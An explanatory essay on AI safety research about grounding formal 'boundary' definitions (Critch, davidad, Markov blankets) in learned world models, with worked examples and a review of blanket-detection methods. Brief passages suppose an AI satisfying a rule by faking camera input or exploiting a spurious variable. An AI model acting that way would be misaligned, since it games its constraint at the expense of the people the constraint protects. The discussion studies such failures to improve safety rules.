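# Grounding Hand-Written Boundary Definitions in a Learned World Model

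## What a boundary definition says and what it needs from a world model

In AI safety research, a boundary definition is a formal, hand-written criterion for what separates a living system from its surroundings. Researchers want to define mathematically what it means to break into a body or a mind, and then forbid an AI system from doing it. Any such definition refers to an inside, an outside and something between them. An AI system, however, works from a world model, which is the part of the system that represents the state of the world and predicts how that state will change. The system usually learns this model from data, and training does not require the model to contain anything labeled "inside" or "outside". Grounding means connecting the terms of the definition to the contents of the model.

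Suppose the designers of a household AI forbid it to act on the interior of the woman who lives in the house except through her senses. The AI may talk to her, show her a photograph or turn on a lamp, but it may not slip a sedative into her tea. To choose what to do, the AI uses its world model to predict what would follow from each plan. The world model is a trained network that represents the whole house, including the woman, as a list of a few thousand numbers at each predicted moment. Nobody has labelled which of those numbers represent her interior and which represent her senses, and the AI can't apply the rule until something identifies them.

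The usual alternative to such a rule is to have the AI learn human values from examples and to trust that what it learned still holds in situations the examples don't cover. A boundary rule requires much less. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, begins his *«Boundaries» Sequence* (2022) by arguing in *«Boundaries», Part 1* that the axioms of game theory lack the concept of a boundary. He wants to treat boundaries as more fundamental than preferences. One reason, which he labels as speculation, is that people who disagree about nearly everything else can still agree on what mutual information is, so a norm written in those terms is more likely to be widely accepted than one that depends on somebody's tastes.

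David Dalrymple, a software engineer who writes as davidad, built the idea into a safety plan. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022) proposes the deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" means concerning duty and prohibition). It is about a world model's trajectories, the possible courses of events as the model plays them out. The hypothesis is that there is a set of features of these trajectories, each understandable to people and scored at zero or below, with two properties. If all the scores stay near zero, humanity very probably survives, and keeping them there is feasible with technology within the reach of science. An AI could keep the scores near zero without knowing what makes a life good. davidad cited Critch's and Scott Garrabrant's work on boundaries as the main reason for his optimism.

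He has since marked that draft as largely outdated. Its successor is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme that davidad directed and now advises at ARIA, a British government research agency. The programme has also changed focus, and its current thesis, Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), concentrates on tools for formal modelling and verification, with cybersecurity as the first application. But the hypothesis is still the clearest statement of what a boundary definition would be for.

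### The concepts underneath

A latent variable is a quantity that is not directly observed and that a model uses to explain or predict its sensor data. For example, the household AI's network might contain a number that rises when the woman is asleep, inferred from a dark bedroom and a long silence. A model's ontology is the set of variables, objects and relations it uses to represent the world. A physicist can predict a patient's temperature from heat flow and a nurse can predict it from infection, using ontologies that hardly overlap. A trained network has whatever ontology its training happened to produce.

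Two quantities X and Y are conditionally independent given a third, Z, if someone who knows Z learns nothing more about X from Y. Conditional mutual information, written I(X ; Y | Z), is the amount, in bits, by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X for someone who already knows Z. It is zero exactly when X and Y are conditionally independent given Z.

Suppose a lamp is on or off with equal probability and stays as it is, and the woman's eye registers its state correctly nine times in ten. If her brain follows only her eye, the conditional mutual information between brain and lamp, given the eye, is zero. If a wire from the lamp to her brain makes the brain follow the lamp instead, the value rises to about 0.47 bits, which is the uncertainty about the lamp that the eye's reading leaves. If the eye is perfect, the value falls back to zero even with the wire in place, because the wire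 carries no information that the eye doesn't. The quantity measures statistical dependence, so it can be zero even when a physical connection exists.

A Markov blanket is a set of variables whose values, once known, make the inside and the outside independent. In the first version of the lamp story, the eye is a blanket between the lamp and the brain.

### Critch's definition

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), Critch defines a living system as a part of the world with a boundary that approximately separates its interior from everything else. The boundary has active features, which direct influence outward, and passive features, which direct influence inward. Together, the boundary and interior carry out a decision-making process that maintains all of these properties, including the process itself. Critch formalizes each part of this definition in turn.

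First comes the world. W stands for its complete state at a moment, every detail included, and a transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. The future depends on the past only through the present, which makes the world a Markov chain. (Critch knowingly leaves relativity and quantum mechanics out.) Then he splits W into four variables:

- V, the viscera, meaning the interior of the system;
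- A, the active boundary: the boundary features that the viscera mostly control, which one can read as actions;
- P, the passive boundary: the boundary features that the environment mostly controls, which one can read as perceptions;
- E, the environment, meaning all the rest.

The split has to be a bijection, meaning that each world state corresponds to exactly one combination of values for V, A, P and E, and each combination to exactly one world state. Together, the four variables then cover the whole state without overlap. They needn't be regions of space. For the woman in the house, V might be the state of her brain and organs, P the state of her retinas, eardrums and skin receptors, and A the state of her muscles and voice. E would then include the state of the furniture, the street and the AI.

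Critch's causal diagram shows which variables at one time step influence which variables at the next. It has twelve of the sixteen possible arrows, leaving out those from E to V, E to A, V to P, and V to E. Light from a lamp therefore takes two steps to reach her brain, because E has to change P before P can change V.

No real organism is sealed that well, so Critch measures the leaks. With a subscript t for the time step:

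Infil(φ) = Agg over t of I( (Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ )

Exfil(φ) = Agg over t of I( (Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁) ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ )

Here φ is a probability distribution over entire histories of the world, and Agg combines the time steps, for example by taking their average or maximum. Infiltration is what the environment reveals about the system's next interior state and next action to someone who already knows its present interior, actions and perceptions. The sedative raises infiltration, since nothing in her senses accounts for her falling asleep. Exfiltration is what her interior reveals about what happens next outside, beyond what her actions and the present surroundings already reveal. A device that read her thoughts from stray electrical activity would raise exfiltration. When both are zero, the boundary is perfect. Critch calls the ordinary, imperfect boundary an "approximate directed Markov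 blanket", directed because it has distinguishable channels in and out.

The last part concerns decision rules, which are functions that take the present V, A and P, but not the environment, and return probabilities for the next V and A. Critch scores a rule by its description error, meaning how badly it predicts what the system really does, and suggests measuring this with KL divergence, a standard measure of how surprising one distribution's samples are to someone who expected another. A rule can have zero error only if the environment makes no direct difference to the next V and A, which means that infiltration is zero. With KL divergence, the average error of any rule at a given step equals the infiltration at that step plus a non-negative term for how far the rule falls short of the best prediction that V, A and P allow. No rule can therefore have an average error lower than the infiltration.

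A system counts as living over some stretch of time if one rule from a chosen family fits it throughout. Survival matters because the system's own choices must not soon make the rule a bad description of it. A bacterium that swims into bleach, for example, stops following any rule for bacteria. Critch stresses that the fit has nothing to do with wisdom, since a person who makes terrible decisions in her usual way fits her rule very well. He gives the environment a matching "situation rule", which predicts the next P and E from the present A, P and E, and fits only while the surroundings stay hospitable.

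### From leaks to violations

These quantities measure how intact a boundary is, but a prohibition also needs a definition of violation. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (Chris Lakin, 2023) defines a violation as infiltration across a human being's Markov blanket. Shining a light in someone's eyes is not a violation, because the light affects the brain only through the eyes. Lakin grants that real blankets leak all the time, for instance through viruses in the air, and adds that people work to limit the leakage. A workable rule would therefore have to apply to the infiltration that the AI adds.

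Critch is more permissive. He imagines two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. If each opens up according to its own decision rule, the exchange crosses their boundaries without violating them. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), a dialogue with Lakin, davidad points out the same problem in surgery, where an overzealous protector would stop the blade from entering a patient who had agreed to the operation. He thinks Critch's idea of "boundary protocols" would deal with this, but admits that he can't yet see how to fill in the mathematics.

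davidad has his own account of a violation, which he gave in a comment under Lakin's *Agent membranes and formalizing safety* (2024). An action pierces a boundary when it causes the abstract model of that boundary to predict worse than it otherwise would have. The standard of comparison is the best model that uses the same variables but lets influences cross freely. This is close kin to Critch's measure. If the abstract model is the best one without crossing arrows, and KL divergence is the error, then the gap between the two models is the infiltration.

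In davidad's examples, speaking to someone and distracting them probably doesn't pierce a boundary, but a sound loud enough to do damage would. Walling up a house in concrete with its owner inside probably does, because a model of typical people predicts that they can walk out to the nearby streets. Destroying all of a person's food without touching her body almost surely doesn't, so he concludes that his plan needs some separate positive goals, such as clean water and sustenance. He calls advertising a weak point because familiar advertising can already be bad for people and still fit the model of normal human interaction. He would therefore add other safeguards against manipulation, perhaps even a ban on superhuman systems initiating communication with people.

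All these verdicts depend on a model that already represents the person. In the same reply, davidad says that his boundaries divide a causal model, not physical space. The causal model is an abstraction from the detailed physical world model, and someone or something must already have made that abstraction.

### What the definition leaves blank

Critch's definition assumes that V, A, P and E have already been supplied. It specifies maps from W to each of them and the properties those maps should have, but gives no procedure for finding the maps. In the comments on Critch's post, Garrabrant, a mathematician of agency, doubted that a boundary splits cleanly into an active and a passive half, since some parts might seem to be controlled by both sides or by neither. Critch replied that one could settle this feature by feature with Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing credit among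 contributors, here V and E. But this requires a list of features, and Critch acknowledges that how to factor the boundary into fine-grained features "in the first place" is a separate question. The definition also leaves open the distribution φ and the family of decision rules. The formulas alone can't be expected to pick out the right variables, because many different splits score well on them.

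The definition also covers far more than an AI can represent. Critch says that his four variables are not a simplified description and that together they "describe literally everything in the world". No AI holds a description that complete. The household system infers a compressed state, Z, from cameras and microphones, and Z is vastly smaller than W. Grounding therefore depends on compressed counterparts of Critch's variables. He mentions that these could exist inside the mind of the organism or of another organism, but leaves them for a possible later post.

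The definition as it stands cannot be applied exactly to a compressed world model. Two states of the world that differ only by the position of one molecule in the woman's liver will almost always give the AI the same Z. Critch's maps are lossless, so they assign those two states different values, which no function of Z can do when Z is the same for both. The AI can therefore have at best coarse versions of V, A, P and E, and a boundary that screens off the environment in full detail may fail to do so once the variables are coarse.

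Suppose the lamp glows in one of four equally likely colours. Her eye registers the exact colour and passes it to her brain, so infiltration is zero. But if the AI's model represents the lamp and the brain in full and keeps only "warm" or "cool" for the retina, the same formula gives one bit of infiltration when the signal arrives. This happens because the model has discarded the part of P that carried the signal, even though nobody has touched her brain. A model can also miss real infiltration. If it has no variable for what is dissolved in the tea, the sedative may register as no infiltration.

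The gap has to be filled by a grounding map, a function that takes a world model's internal state and returns values for the variables in the boundary definition. The map is right if two routes from a state of the world to a coarse reading of V, A, P and E give nearly the same answer. One route applies Critch's maps and then drops detail. The other goes through the AI's sensors into Z, then applies the grounding map to Z.

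That requirement is hard to meet because the AI checks plans before carrying them out, so it will mostly use the map on imagined futures. The map has to be right about these, including strange ones unlike anything in the training data. It also has to keep tracking the same woman as she walks from the kitchen into the garden, so it can't be a fixed list of positions in the network. One commenter under Lakin's 2023 post expected that blankets could still work for things that move if they are defined by statistical independence rather than by fixed nodes in a diagram, but called the bookkeeping tricky.

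Lakin asks how an AI would detect the blankets and suggests that perhaps it could discover them by causal analysis of the world. davidad would rather avoid the question by having people help make the ontology from the start.

### Ontology identification

The missing map is an instance of the problem Eliezer Yudkowsky describes in Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*. The problem is to find what corresponds to one of our concepts inside a model whose concepts we did not choose. Yudkowsky's example is a diamond maximiser, an imaginary program with unlimited computing power whose task is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. He picked diamond because it seems to raise no hard questions of value. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. Even so, someone writing this goal by hand could fail in two separate ways.

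Unknown substrate means that we may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of. A carbon atom has a nucleus with six protons, protons consist of quarks, and quarks might consist of something nobody has discovered. Unknown representation means that we may know what a diamond is but not how to find one in the agent's model.

Yudkowsky illustrates the second difficulty with the example of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about how its actions lead to its sensory inputs. Each hypothesis is a program, and the only part with a settled meaning is its output, the predicted stream of bits from, say, a webcam. The best program may contain an atom-by-atom model of the room, but there is no general rule for getting a count of diamonds from an arbitrary program. Rewarding the agent for pictures of diamonds wouldn't help, because it could put pictures in front of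 its own webcam. A boundary rule that only required the woman to look unharmed in camera footage would fail for the same reason.

Fixing the agent's representation by hand can still leave the word "diamond" referring to something other than our diamonds. Yudkowsky imagines AIXI-atomic, an agent that considers only hypotheses that are simulated universes of classical atoms. Its programmers can count the diamonds in any of these directly. But the real universe is quantum-mechanical, so none of the hypotheses describes it. The simplest one that still fits the data is a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer, which simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the webcam. The agent then tries to maximise diamond in the universe outside that computer, and it is unclear what this would make it do in ours.

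Yudkowsky expects the trouble to start well before any discovery of new physics, because any practical system would use a map with several levels, thinking of wings when it designs an aeroplane and of atoms when it does chemistry. It could find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it found anything beneath quarks. For a trained network, another round of training might be enough to change the representation.

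Critch's definition of "the woman's interior" handles the substrate difficulty better than the diamond count did for "diamond", but it does no better on representation. The definition doesn't mention atoms, cells or skin, and conditional mutual information is defined for any variables, so a revolution in physics would not change the formulas. Because the formulas accept any variables, they also don't specify which numbers in the network to feed into them.

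Some of the answers will also be moral judgments. Yudkowsky notes that a diamond maximiser that learns about neutrons must decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon, and he compares this to people deciding whether a chimpanzee is a person once they think of minds as made of parts. Boundaries raise similar questions. A reader of the dialogue between Lakin and davidad asked when a foetus gets its own boundary, and how much ethanol one may feed somebody before it becomes a violation. A grounding map returns some value in these cases even if nobody considered them when making it.

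Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments on Yudkowsky's page that the example is misleading. He argued that diamond is so simple that it tempts people to write the definition straight into the agent's ontology, which everyone agrees is a dead end for real goals. A system that learned from its perceptions what a word refers to, as one learns a language, could use the same mechanism again after its model of physics changed, and its beliefs about the referent would most likely adjust without help. Christiano did grant that there is some real problem in getting an agent to care about things in the world and not just about its inputs. His objection is a serious one for boundary definitions, which were attractive because people could write them down without relying on learning. If he is right, the sensible way to get a grounding map is to learn it.

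## Why the criterion does not choose its own variables

Searching for the variables would take less work than learning a grounding map, so it is worth testing first. Critch's definition already states what V, A, P and E have to do, so an AI could try the possible ways of splitting its world model into four variables and keep the split that leaks least. People would write the criterion by hand, and the search would find the woman without anyone labeling anything. Lakin leans this way. In a footnote to *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, he grants that it isn't clear how to specify the environment in advance, but expects it to be roughly everything except the human.

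The idea already fails in a world with two variables.

### Two rooms

Take two adjoining rooms, and let x₁ and x₂ be how far each room's temperature is from its usual value. At every step a room keeps 80% of its own deviation and picks up 10% of its neighbour's. Draughts and sunlight add a random nudge with a variance of one, independent of everything else:

x₁(t+1) = 0.8 x₁(t) + 0.1 x₂(t) + noise

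x₂(t+1) = 0.1 x₁(t) + 0.8 x₂(t) + noise

The coefficients form the matrix M = [[0.8, 0.1], [0.1, 0.8]].

Let room 1 be the inside and room 2 the environment. The rooms have no actions or perceptions, so A and P are empty, and infiltration is the information the current x₂ adds about the next x₁ when the current x₁ is already known. If the noise is Gaussian, this is half the base-2 logarithm of a ratio of two variances. The numerator is the variance of the next x₁ given only the current x₁, which is 1 + 0.1² × v, where v is the variance of the current x₂ given the current x₁. The denominator is the variance of the next x₁ given both current values, which is 1 because only the fresh noise is still unknown. In the long run each room's variance settles at about 3.61 and their covariance at about 1.65, so v ≈ 2.86. Infiltration is therefore ½ log₂(1.0286), or about 0.020 bits per step. By symmetry,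 exfiltration is the same.

Now describe the same house with two other variables, the scaled sum s = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and the scaled difference d = (x₁ − x₂)/√2. Anyone who knows s and d can work out both temperatures and the reverse, so this split is a bijection, as Critch requires. The equations become:

s(t+1) = 0.9 s(t) + noise

d(t+1) = 0.7 d(t) + noise

The factors 0.9 and 0.7 are the eigenvalues of M, and the two noises are again independent with variance one. Neither d nor s appears in the other's equation, so infiltration and exfiltration are both exactly zero.

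So a search for the least leaky split would return the overall warmth of the house, s, and the imbalance between its two halves, instead of the rooms. Nobody could enter or wall off either of these. If an AI were forbidden only to interfere with s, it could cool one room by five degrees as long as it heated the other by five.

The other part of Critch's definition, the decision rule, favors these spurious splits instead of excluding them. The smallest error a rule can achieve equals the infiltration, so a split with no infiltration has a rule that fits perfectly. For s, the rule is "multiply by 0.9 and add noise". The best possible rule for room 1 multiplies by about 0.846 and still has an average error of 0.020 bits, because it doesn't have the state of room 2 as an input. The survival condition doesn't exclude s, the warmth of the house, either. By that condition, s survives better than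 any living thing, because it can never reach a value at which its rule stops working, as the bacterium does in bleach.

The choice of φ, the distribution over histories, matters for the rooms. If room 2's starting temperature is known exactly, v is zero and nothing infiltrates at the first step. If it could be almost anything, with v = 100, the same thin wall leaks half a bit. A φ with large disturbances will therefore expose boundaries that score well only because nothing disturbs them. But it won't expose s and d, which score zero under every φ in which the rooms obey these equations.

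### How far the example generalises

A defender of the criterion could fairly object that s has neither passive nor active features, while the living systems in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* have both. Perhaps the search should accept only splits in which both kinds of feature have some effect.

Even so, the criterion can still favor the wrong variables. Imagine twins who obey identical linear equations, each with an interior, actions, perceptions and immediate surroundings. Their boundaries are perfect except that each interior has a small direct influence on the other. If one twin is the system, infiltration is positive. Suppose we instead add the twins' interiors together, do the same for their actions and perceptions, and count everything else as environment. The influence between the twins becomes an influence of the summed interior on itself, so both measures fall to zero. This composite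 can still sense and act, and it scores better than either real person.

Linear worlds almost always contain something of this kind. With three or more variables and fresh noise at each step, linear algebra guarantees that there is a weighted sum whose next value depends only on its present value, or a pair of sums that depend only on each other. Taking that sum or pair as the inside makes infiltration exactly zero. In almost every such world, the remaining variables can also be chosen to depend only on each other, which makes exfiltration zero too.

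Two variables can escape, but only partly. Change the sign of one of the 0.1s in the house, so that warmth in room 2 now cools room 1. The eigenvalues become complex and no weighted sum is closed any more. Infiltration into room 1 is still 0.020 bits. But the combined size of the deviations, √(x₁² + x₂²), has zero infiltration, because its next value depends on its present value and on noise that has no preferred direction. (It does exfiltrate, since large deviations make the balance between the rooms steadier.)

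Real organisms aren't linear, and a perfect split isn't guaranteed in a noisy nonlinear world, so only a weaker version of the argument carries over. Conditional mutual information stays the same when a variable is recoded without losing information, so the formulas can't distinguish a temperature from a scrambled mixture that plays the same statistical role. A real organism also leaks, so a spurious split only has to leak less to score better. Some spurious splits are always available. For example, if V contains the whole world and E has only one possible value, both measures are zero because there is nothing outside to leak.

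The natural repair is to search only among variables that each belong to one place. This works for the house because we already know which room each variable describes. The sum and difference each involve both rooms, so the search excludes them, and the only splits left are room 1 against room 2 and the reverse. But a trained network's latent variables aren't labeled with locations, and several different sets of them may fit the training data equally well. A search limited to local variables therefore needs an ontology that already includes locations, which is a large part of what the grounding map was supposed to supply.

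Critch didn't want to require locality, since he says his variables need not match regions of space. When Garrabrant read a draft, he asked to keep the word "boundary" for subdividing physical space and to use "frame" for factoring the world into features. Critch agreed that these are different operations. Requiring locality would make his definition subdivide space instead of factoring the world into features. It also wouldn't be enough to pick out people, because a sealed thermos flask is as local as a person and very likely leaks less.

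### An agent that moves

People also move around, which is a problem even for a model whose variables have locations. In November 2023 Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, published an argument for this that he credits to his colleague Sam Eisenstat. The argument starts with a model close to physics, in which each variable describes a small region of space at a particular time and arrows show what influences what. A Markov blanket in such a model is a set of variables that cuts the graph in two. Suppose the woman is in the kitchen and the doorbell may or may not ring. If it rings, she walks to the hall, and if it doesn't, she stays. A minute later the kitchen variables describe her in some histories and an empty chair in others, so no fixed set of variables contains all of her and nothing else in every history.

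Waiting to see where she goes doesn't help, because a blanket is defined by the probabilities of the variables before their values are known. Once all the values are known, no variable adds information about any other, so every set of variables is trivially a blanket.

This problem affects anything that responds to stimuli, which includes nearly everything worth calling an agent. Demski saw that blankets could still work if the model had one variable for the woman at each moment, wherever she is. A variable for each of her neurons would also work. But building either model requires already knowing where she is, so we no longer need the blanket to identify her.

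Even if a woman never left her chair, a list of the molecules in her skin would go out of date. *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on* (2022), a commentary on the use of blankets in biology, points out that living systems continually destroy and rebuild their boundaries along with their other parts. It concludes that stable blankets are not a feature of organisms.

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of abstraction, replied that Demski's notion of a blanket was too narrow, because cutting a graph is only one way to get conditional independence. Variables defined as functions of the physical state can also provide it. "The temperature of her skin" and "the light falling on her eyes" are such functions, and they still apply to her when she moves into the hall. Critch's maps can already represent these variables, because each map takes the whole world state as its input.

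Wentworth then raised the objection he had expected to his own reply. If we don't know where the agent will be, we presumably don't know which function of the variables is its blanket, so the simple account still lacks a way to locate the agent. Demski defended the reply against this objection, arguing that you can know that skin temperature, lighting and so on together form a blanket without knowing where the skin is. Demski also added a note to the original argument saying that it had unnecessarily assumed that a blanket must relate neatly to a causal model.

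This was a partial retraction. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* records an earlier conversation in which Demski could name no existing framework that would work, though he saw no fundamental reason why one couldn't exist. After Wentworth's reply, he still thought something was missing. If the blanket's variables aren't built from a causal graph, they aren't guaranteed to have the sensible causal properties that Critch needs to speak of inputs and outputs. By Demski's account, Eisenstat was somewhat satisfied but had further questions.

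The two rooms show why causal properties matter. If a window is opened in room 1, so that the room keeps only 60% of its warmth at each step, one number in M changes, from 0.8 to 0.6. When the same system is described by s and d, all four numbers change and the two variables begin to affect each other. The perfectly sealed "entities" are now different mixtures, one of which gives room 2 about 2.4 times the weight of room 1, while the rooms remain the same variables. A criterion based on which variables keep their identity when one mechanism is altered might therefore select the rooms. But applying it requires a prior notion of what counts as altering one mechanism, and anyone who took s and d as basic would describe the open window as four changes.

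Wentworth and Demski can both be right on the question of where the agent is. The statement "her skin is a blanket" doesn't specify where her skin is. But the household AI has to evaluate the function on an actual state of its model, and a program that returns the temperature of her skin must find her skin. Derived variables show that a suitable map can exist but don't provide one.

### Whose boundary is it?

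Neuroscientists and philosophers had already argued about this on a larger scale. Karl Friston's free energy principle holds, roughly, that anything that persists behaves as if it minimises its surprise at what it senses, and he uses Markov blankets to mark off the thing that persists. Critch found that a recent textbook by Friston and two co-authors divides the world almost exactly as he does, but Critch rejects the claim that organisms minimise surprise.

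*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) argues that this literature uses "Markov blanket" for two different things. A "Pearl blanket", named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is a feature of a model that determines which variables a statistician can ignore when estimating another. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real boundary in the world, such as a cell membrane. The paper compares the first to the contour lines on a map and the second to the mountains.

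Bruineberg and colleagues' main example is a simulation from Friston's *Life as we know it* (2013), in which particles drift in a "primordial soup" and affect their neighbours through short-range forces. Friston recorded which particles influenced which electrochemically, designated the eight most densely coupled as internal, and traced their blanket through the network of influences. When coloured in, the blanket surrounds the eight like a membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues object that Friston made the important choices, including the number eight and the decision to count electrochemical forces but not Newtonian ones. A different threshold for "coupled" would also have produced a different network. They add that a ring of neighbours around the chosen particles is unsurprising because the forces are short-range.

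They also give a case in which the standard recipe puts the boundary in the wrong place. In a directed graph, a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. When a doctor taps a patient's knee with a hammer, the hammer can make the same spinal neurons fire as a command from the patient's brain can, so it is another cause of one of the command's effects. If the brain's command is the internal state, the hammer becomes part of the patient's boundary.

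Critch's version avoids that result because it looks at influences from one step to the next and never adds a variable to the boundary merely for sharing an effect with the interior. But the modeler still has to classify the spinal neurons. If the command is interior, the tap counts as infiltration when the neurons are active boundary, and the command counts as exfiltration when they are passive boundary. Both leaks disappear if the command is an action and the neurons are perceptions, but that is an odd way to describe the spine. A finer model with a tendon between the hammer and the neurons would change the options again. Bruineberg and colleagues take this dependence on the model to be the deeper problem. Anyone who wants to infer a real boundary from a model first needs a principled reason for using that model, and it is then unclear how much the blanket adds.

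Requiring the thing inside a blanket to behave like an agent doesn't rule out many blankets. Some of Friston's defenders proposed counting only blankets around systems that minimise free energy. But researchers have since fitted that description to the Earth's climate and to the Watt governor, the spinning device that regulates a steam engine.

The journal printed 35 commentaries with the article. Kiefer and Hohwy's *Bayesian realism and structural representation* defends a realist view of blankets. Several commentaries, including Mark Sprevak's and Wanja Wiese's, accept it as ordinary scientific practice that scientists put their own assumptions into the model. That view is reasonable for a science that can correct its models, but less reassuring for a safety rule, where the modeller's choice determines what the AI may do to somebody.

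Daniel Yon and Philip Corlett offered a third possibility that suits the grounding problem better. People and other animals may represent a boundary between what they control and what they don't, and may test it by acting and watching what follows. A blanket could then be part of how a mind represents the world, whatever its standing in physics. An AI's world model might likewise contain its own representation of where the woman ends. But Yon and Corlett warn that being able to describe a creature with a blanket doesn't show that the creature uses one. The same is true of a network, even if the blanket has a low infiltration score.

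A more technical commentary by Nathaniel Virgo, Fernando Rosas and Martin Biehl bears on which formula to use. Friston's blankets require the inside and the outside to be independent at a single moment, given the blanket. The inside therefore can't hold any information about the outside that isn't also in the blanket at that moment, so a system with such a blanket has no memory. But the woman remembers that she left the car in the street, even though her present senses carry no information about it. Critch's infiltration avoids this problem because it conditions on her present interior, including her memories, and counts only the information that enters next. The simultaneous test wouldn't favor the two rooms over s and d either, because the rooms' temperatures share about 0.17 bits at any moment, while s and d share none.

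### Newman's objection

Max Newman, a Cambridge mathematician, raised the general form of this difficulty in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928). He was replying to Bertrand Russell, who had argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we know the physical world beyond our perceptions only by its structure, meaning the pattern of relations among its parts. Newman objected that such knowledge would amount to almost nothing. Suppose you learn only that three things stand in some relation that puts them in order. This is true of any three things, such as a lamp, a cup and a spoon, because you can write them in a list and let the relation be "comes earlier in the list". The same method works for any structure. You pair the available objects with the positions in the structure and define the relation to hold wherever the structure requires it. Learning that some relation has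 a given structure therefore tells you only how many things there are. Russell conceded the point in a letter.

The claim "There are four variables that screen each other off in this pattern" is similar to Russell's, but less empty, because the variables have to be functions of one particular world's state and the probabilities come from how that world behaves. The house with the changed sign, for example, has no closed weighted sums. Newman's objection still applies, but less strongly, because the pattern rules out many candidates but leaves far too many. Newman also considered the obvious reply, that the relation must be real and not made up for the occasion. He answered that Russell wasn't entitled to that distinction, because he claimed to know only structure.

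David Lewis thought that we do have a right to it. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) he argued that some properties are more natural than others. Things that share a natural property really resemble each other, and the most natural properties, such as mass and charge, appear in fundamental laws. *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) uses this idea against Hilary Putnam, who had extended an argument much like Newman's to the whole of language. Lewis answered that our words refer to the most natural candidates that fit what we say with them. Putnam had already objected that "refer to natural things" is only one more sentence in need of an interpretation. Lewis replied that the constraint is a fact about what reference requires, not a sentence we add to our theory, and that it holds whether or not anybody states it.

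An engineer can't rely on that. A search returns whatever its scoring rule ranks first, so the rule has to include the preference for natural variables in a form that a computer can evaluate. It also has to use the right notion of naturalness. Physicists routinely replace the positions of two coupled bodies with their centre of mass and their separation, because this decouples the equations. The total warmth of a house is also a natural variable by a physicist's standards, so the search might well rank s first again.

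Some detection algorithms use simplicity as a stand-in and prefer variables with short descriptions. But the length of a description depends on its language. Someone who starts with the room temperatures would describe s as a mixture of the two, while in a network that stores s and d, the temperature of room 1 is the mixture, (s + d)/√2.

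## Searching for boundaries with an algorithm

Simplicity has been fairly tested as a way of choosing among blankets. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) presents an algorithm that takes measurements of many small elements of a system and, without being given the objects' locations, labels each element at each moment as environment, boundary or interior. Beck and Ramstead work in Friston's tradition, but they object that most of its literature assumes a blanket in advance and ties it to fixed components. This excludes flames and living things, which replace their own material.

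Conditional independence alone would give far too many candidate boundaries. Take a row of cells in which each cell's next state depends on its own present state and those of its two neighbours. One cell at one moment has a blanket of ten others: three cells a step earlier, three a step later, and the nearest two on either side at the same moment. The connections between the cells guarantee this blanket, whatever states the cells are in. Every microscopic element therefore has a blanket, so finding blankets isn't enough to identify objects.

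Friston and others had dealt with this by also requiring a thing and its blanket to consist of the same elements for as long as the thing lasts. Beck and Ramstead find that rule both too strict and too loose. It excludes a flame travelling down a fuse, because the flame keeps moving into fresh material, yet it accepts any arbitrary length of the fuse. Letting blankets move admits the flame, but also a vast number of other candidates. So they add a principle unrelated to blankets, preferring the division that gives the simplest account of how the whole system behaves. They admit that this principle falls outside the logic of the free energy principle.

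Trying every division is impractical, because thirty elements with three possible labels each allow about 206 trillion labellings of a single instant. Finding blankets is NP-hard even when they don't move, which means that no known method solves every case without its running time growing very quickly as the system gets larger. Beck and Ramstead instead build the blanket into a statistical model and fit the model to the data. This makes the problem manageable but does not guarantee finding the best division.

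### How the algorithm works

The model summarises the system with three short lists of latent variables: s for the environment, b for the boundary and z for the interior. At each step a matrix A turns the present lists into the next ones, with some random noise on top. Two blocks of A are zero from the start, and the data can't change them:

| | effect of s | effect of b | effect of z |
|---|---|---|---|
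| on the next s (environment) | fitted | fitted | zero |
| on the next b (boundary) | fitted | fitted | fitted |
| on the next z (interior) | zero | fitted | fitted |

The environment and the interior can therefore affect each other only through the boundary. These zeros match two of the four arrows omitted from Critch's diagram. The other two have no counterpart because the fitted model doesn't divide the boundary into actions and perceptions.

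Each observed element then gets a label for each moment, which determines which list the model uses to predict that element's measurements. An element labelled "boundary" depends on b alone. Labels can change over time, but an element can't move between interior and environment without being labelled boundary in between, so the air the woman breathes in would have to count as boundary before it counted as interior. Because the model uses only one list for each element, the algorithm can't treat the sum and difference of two rooms' temperatures as separate objects, provided the modeller measured rooms.

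A label can also have several "roles", which are different formulas linking elements to the same list. For example, burnt and unburnt fuse look nothing alike, but both can be environment.

Beck and Ramstead fit all this by variational expectation maximisation, a standard method for models with hidden quantities, which improves one set of guesses while holding the others still:

1. Given the current estimates of the lists and matrices, compute how probable each label is for each element at each moment.
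2. Given those label probabilities, estimate how s, b and z moved over the whole run.
3. After alternating between these two steps, re-estimate the matrices, the noise and the chances of changing label, and start again.

The algorithm fits the model by trying to increase a score called the evidence lower bound, which never exceeds the logarithm of the average probability the model gives to the data across its possible parameter values. This score builds the preference for simplicity into the code, because a model with more working parts spreads its probability over more possible data. Extra parts therefore lower the score unless they improve the fit enough to make up for it.

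The method only improves on its starting guess, so different guesses can lead to different divisions. Beck and Ramstead therefore ran it at least ten times on each system and reported the run with the highest bound.

### Four simulated systems

Newton's cradle is a desk toy with five balls hanging in a row. When someone lifts a ball at one end and lets go, the ball at the other end flies out. An older, static method that works from the forces between the balls finds a single object centred on the middle ball, no matter how many balls are swinging.

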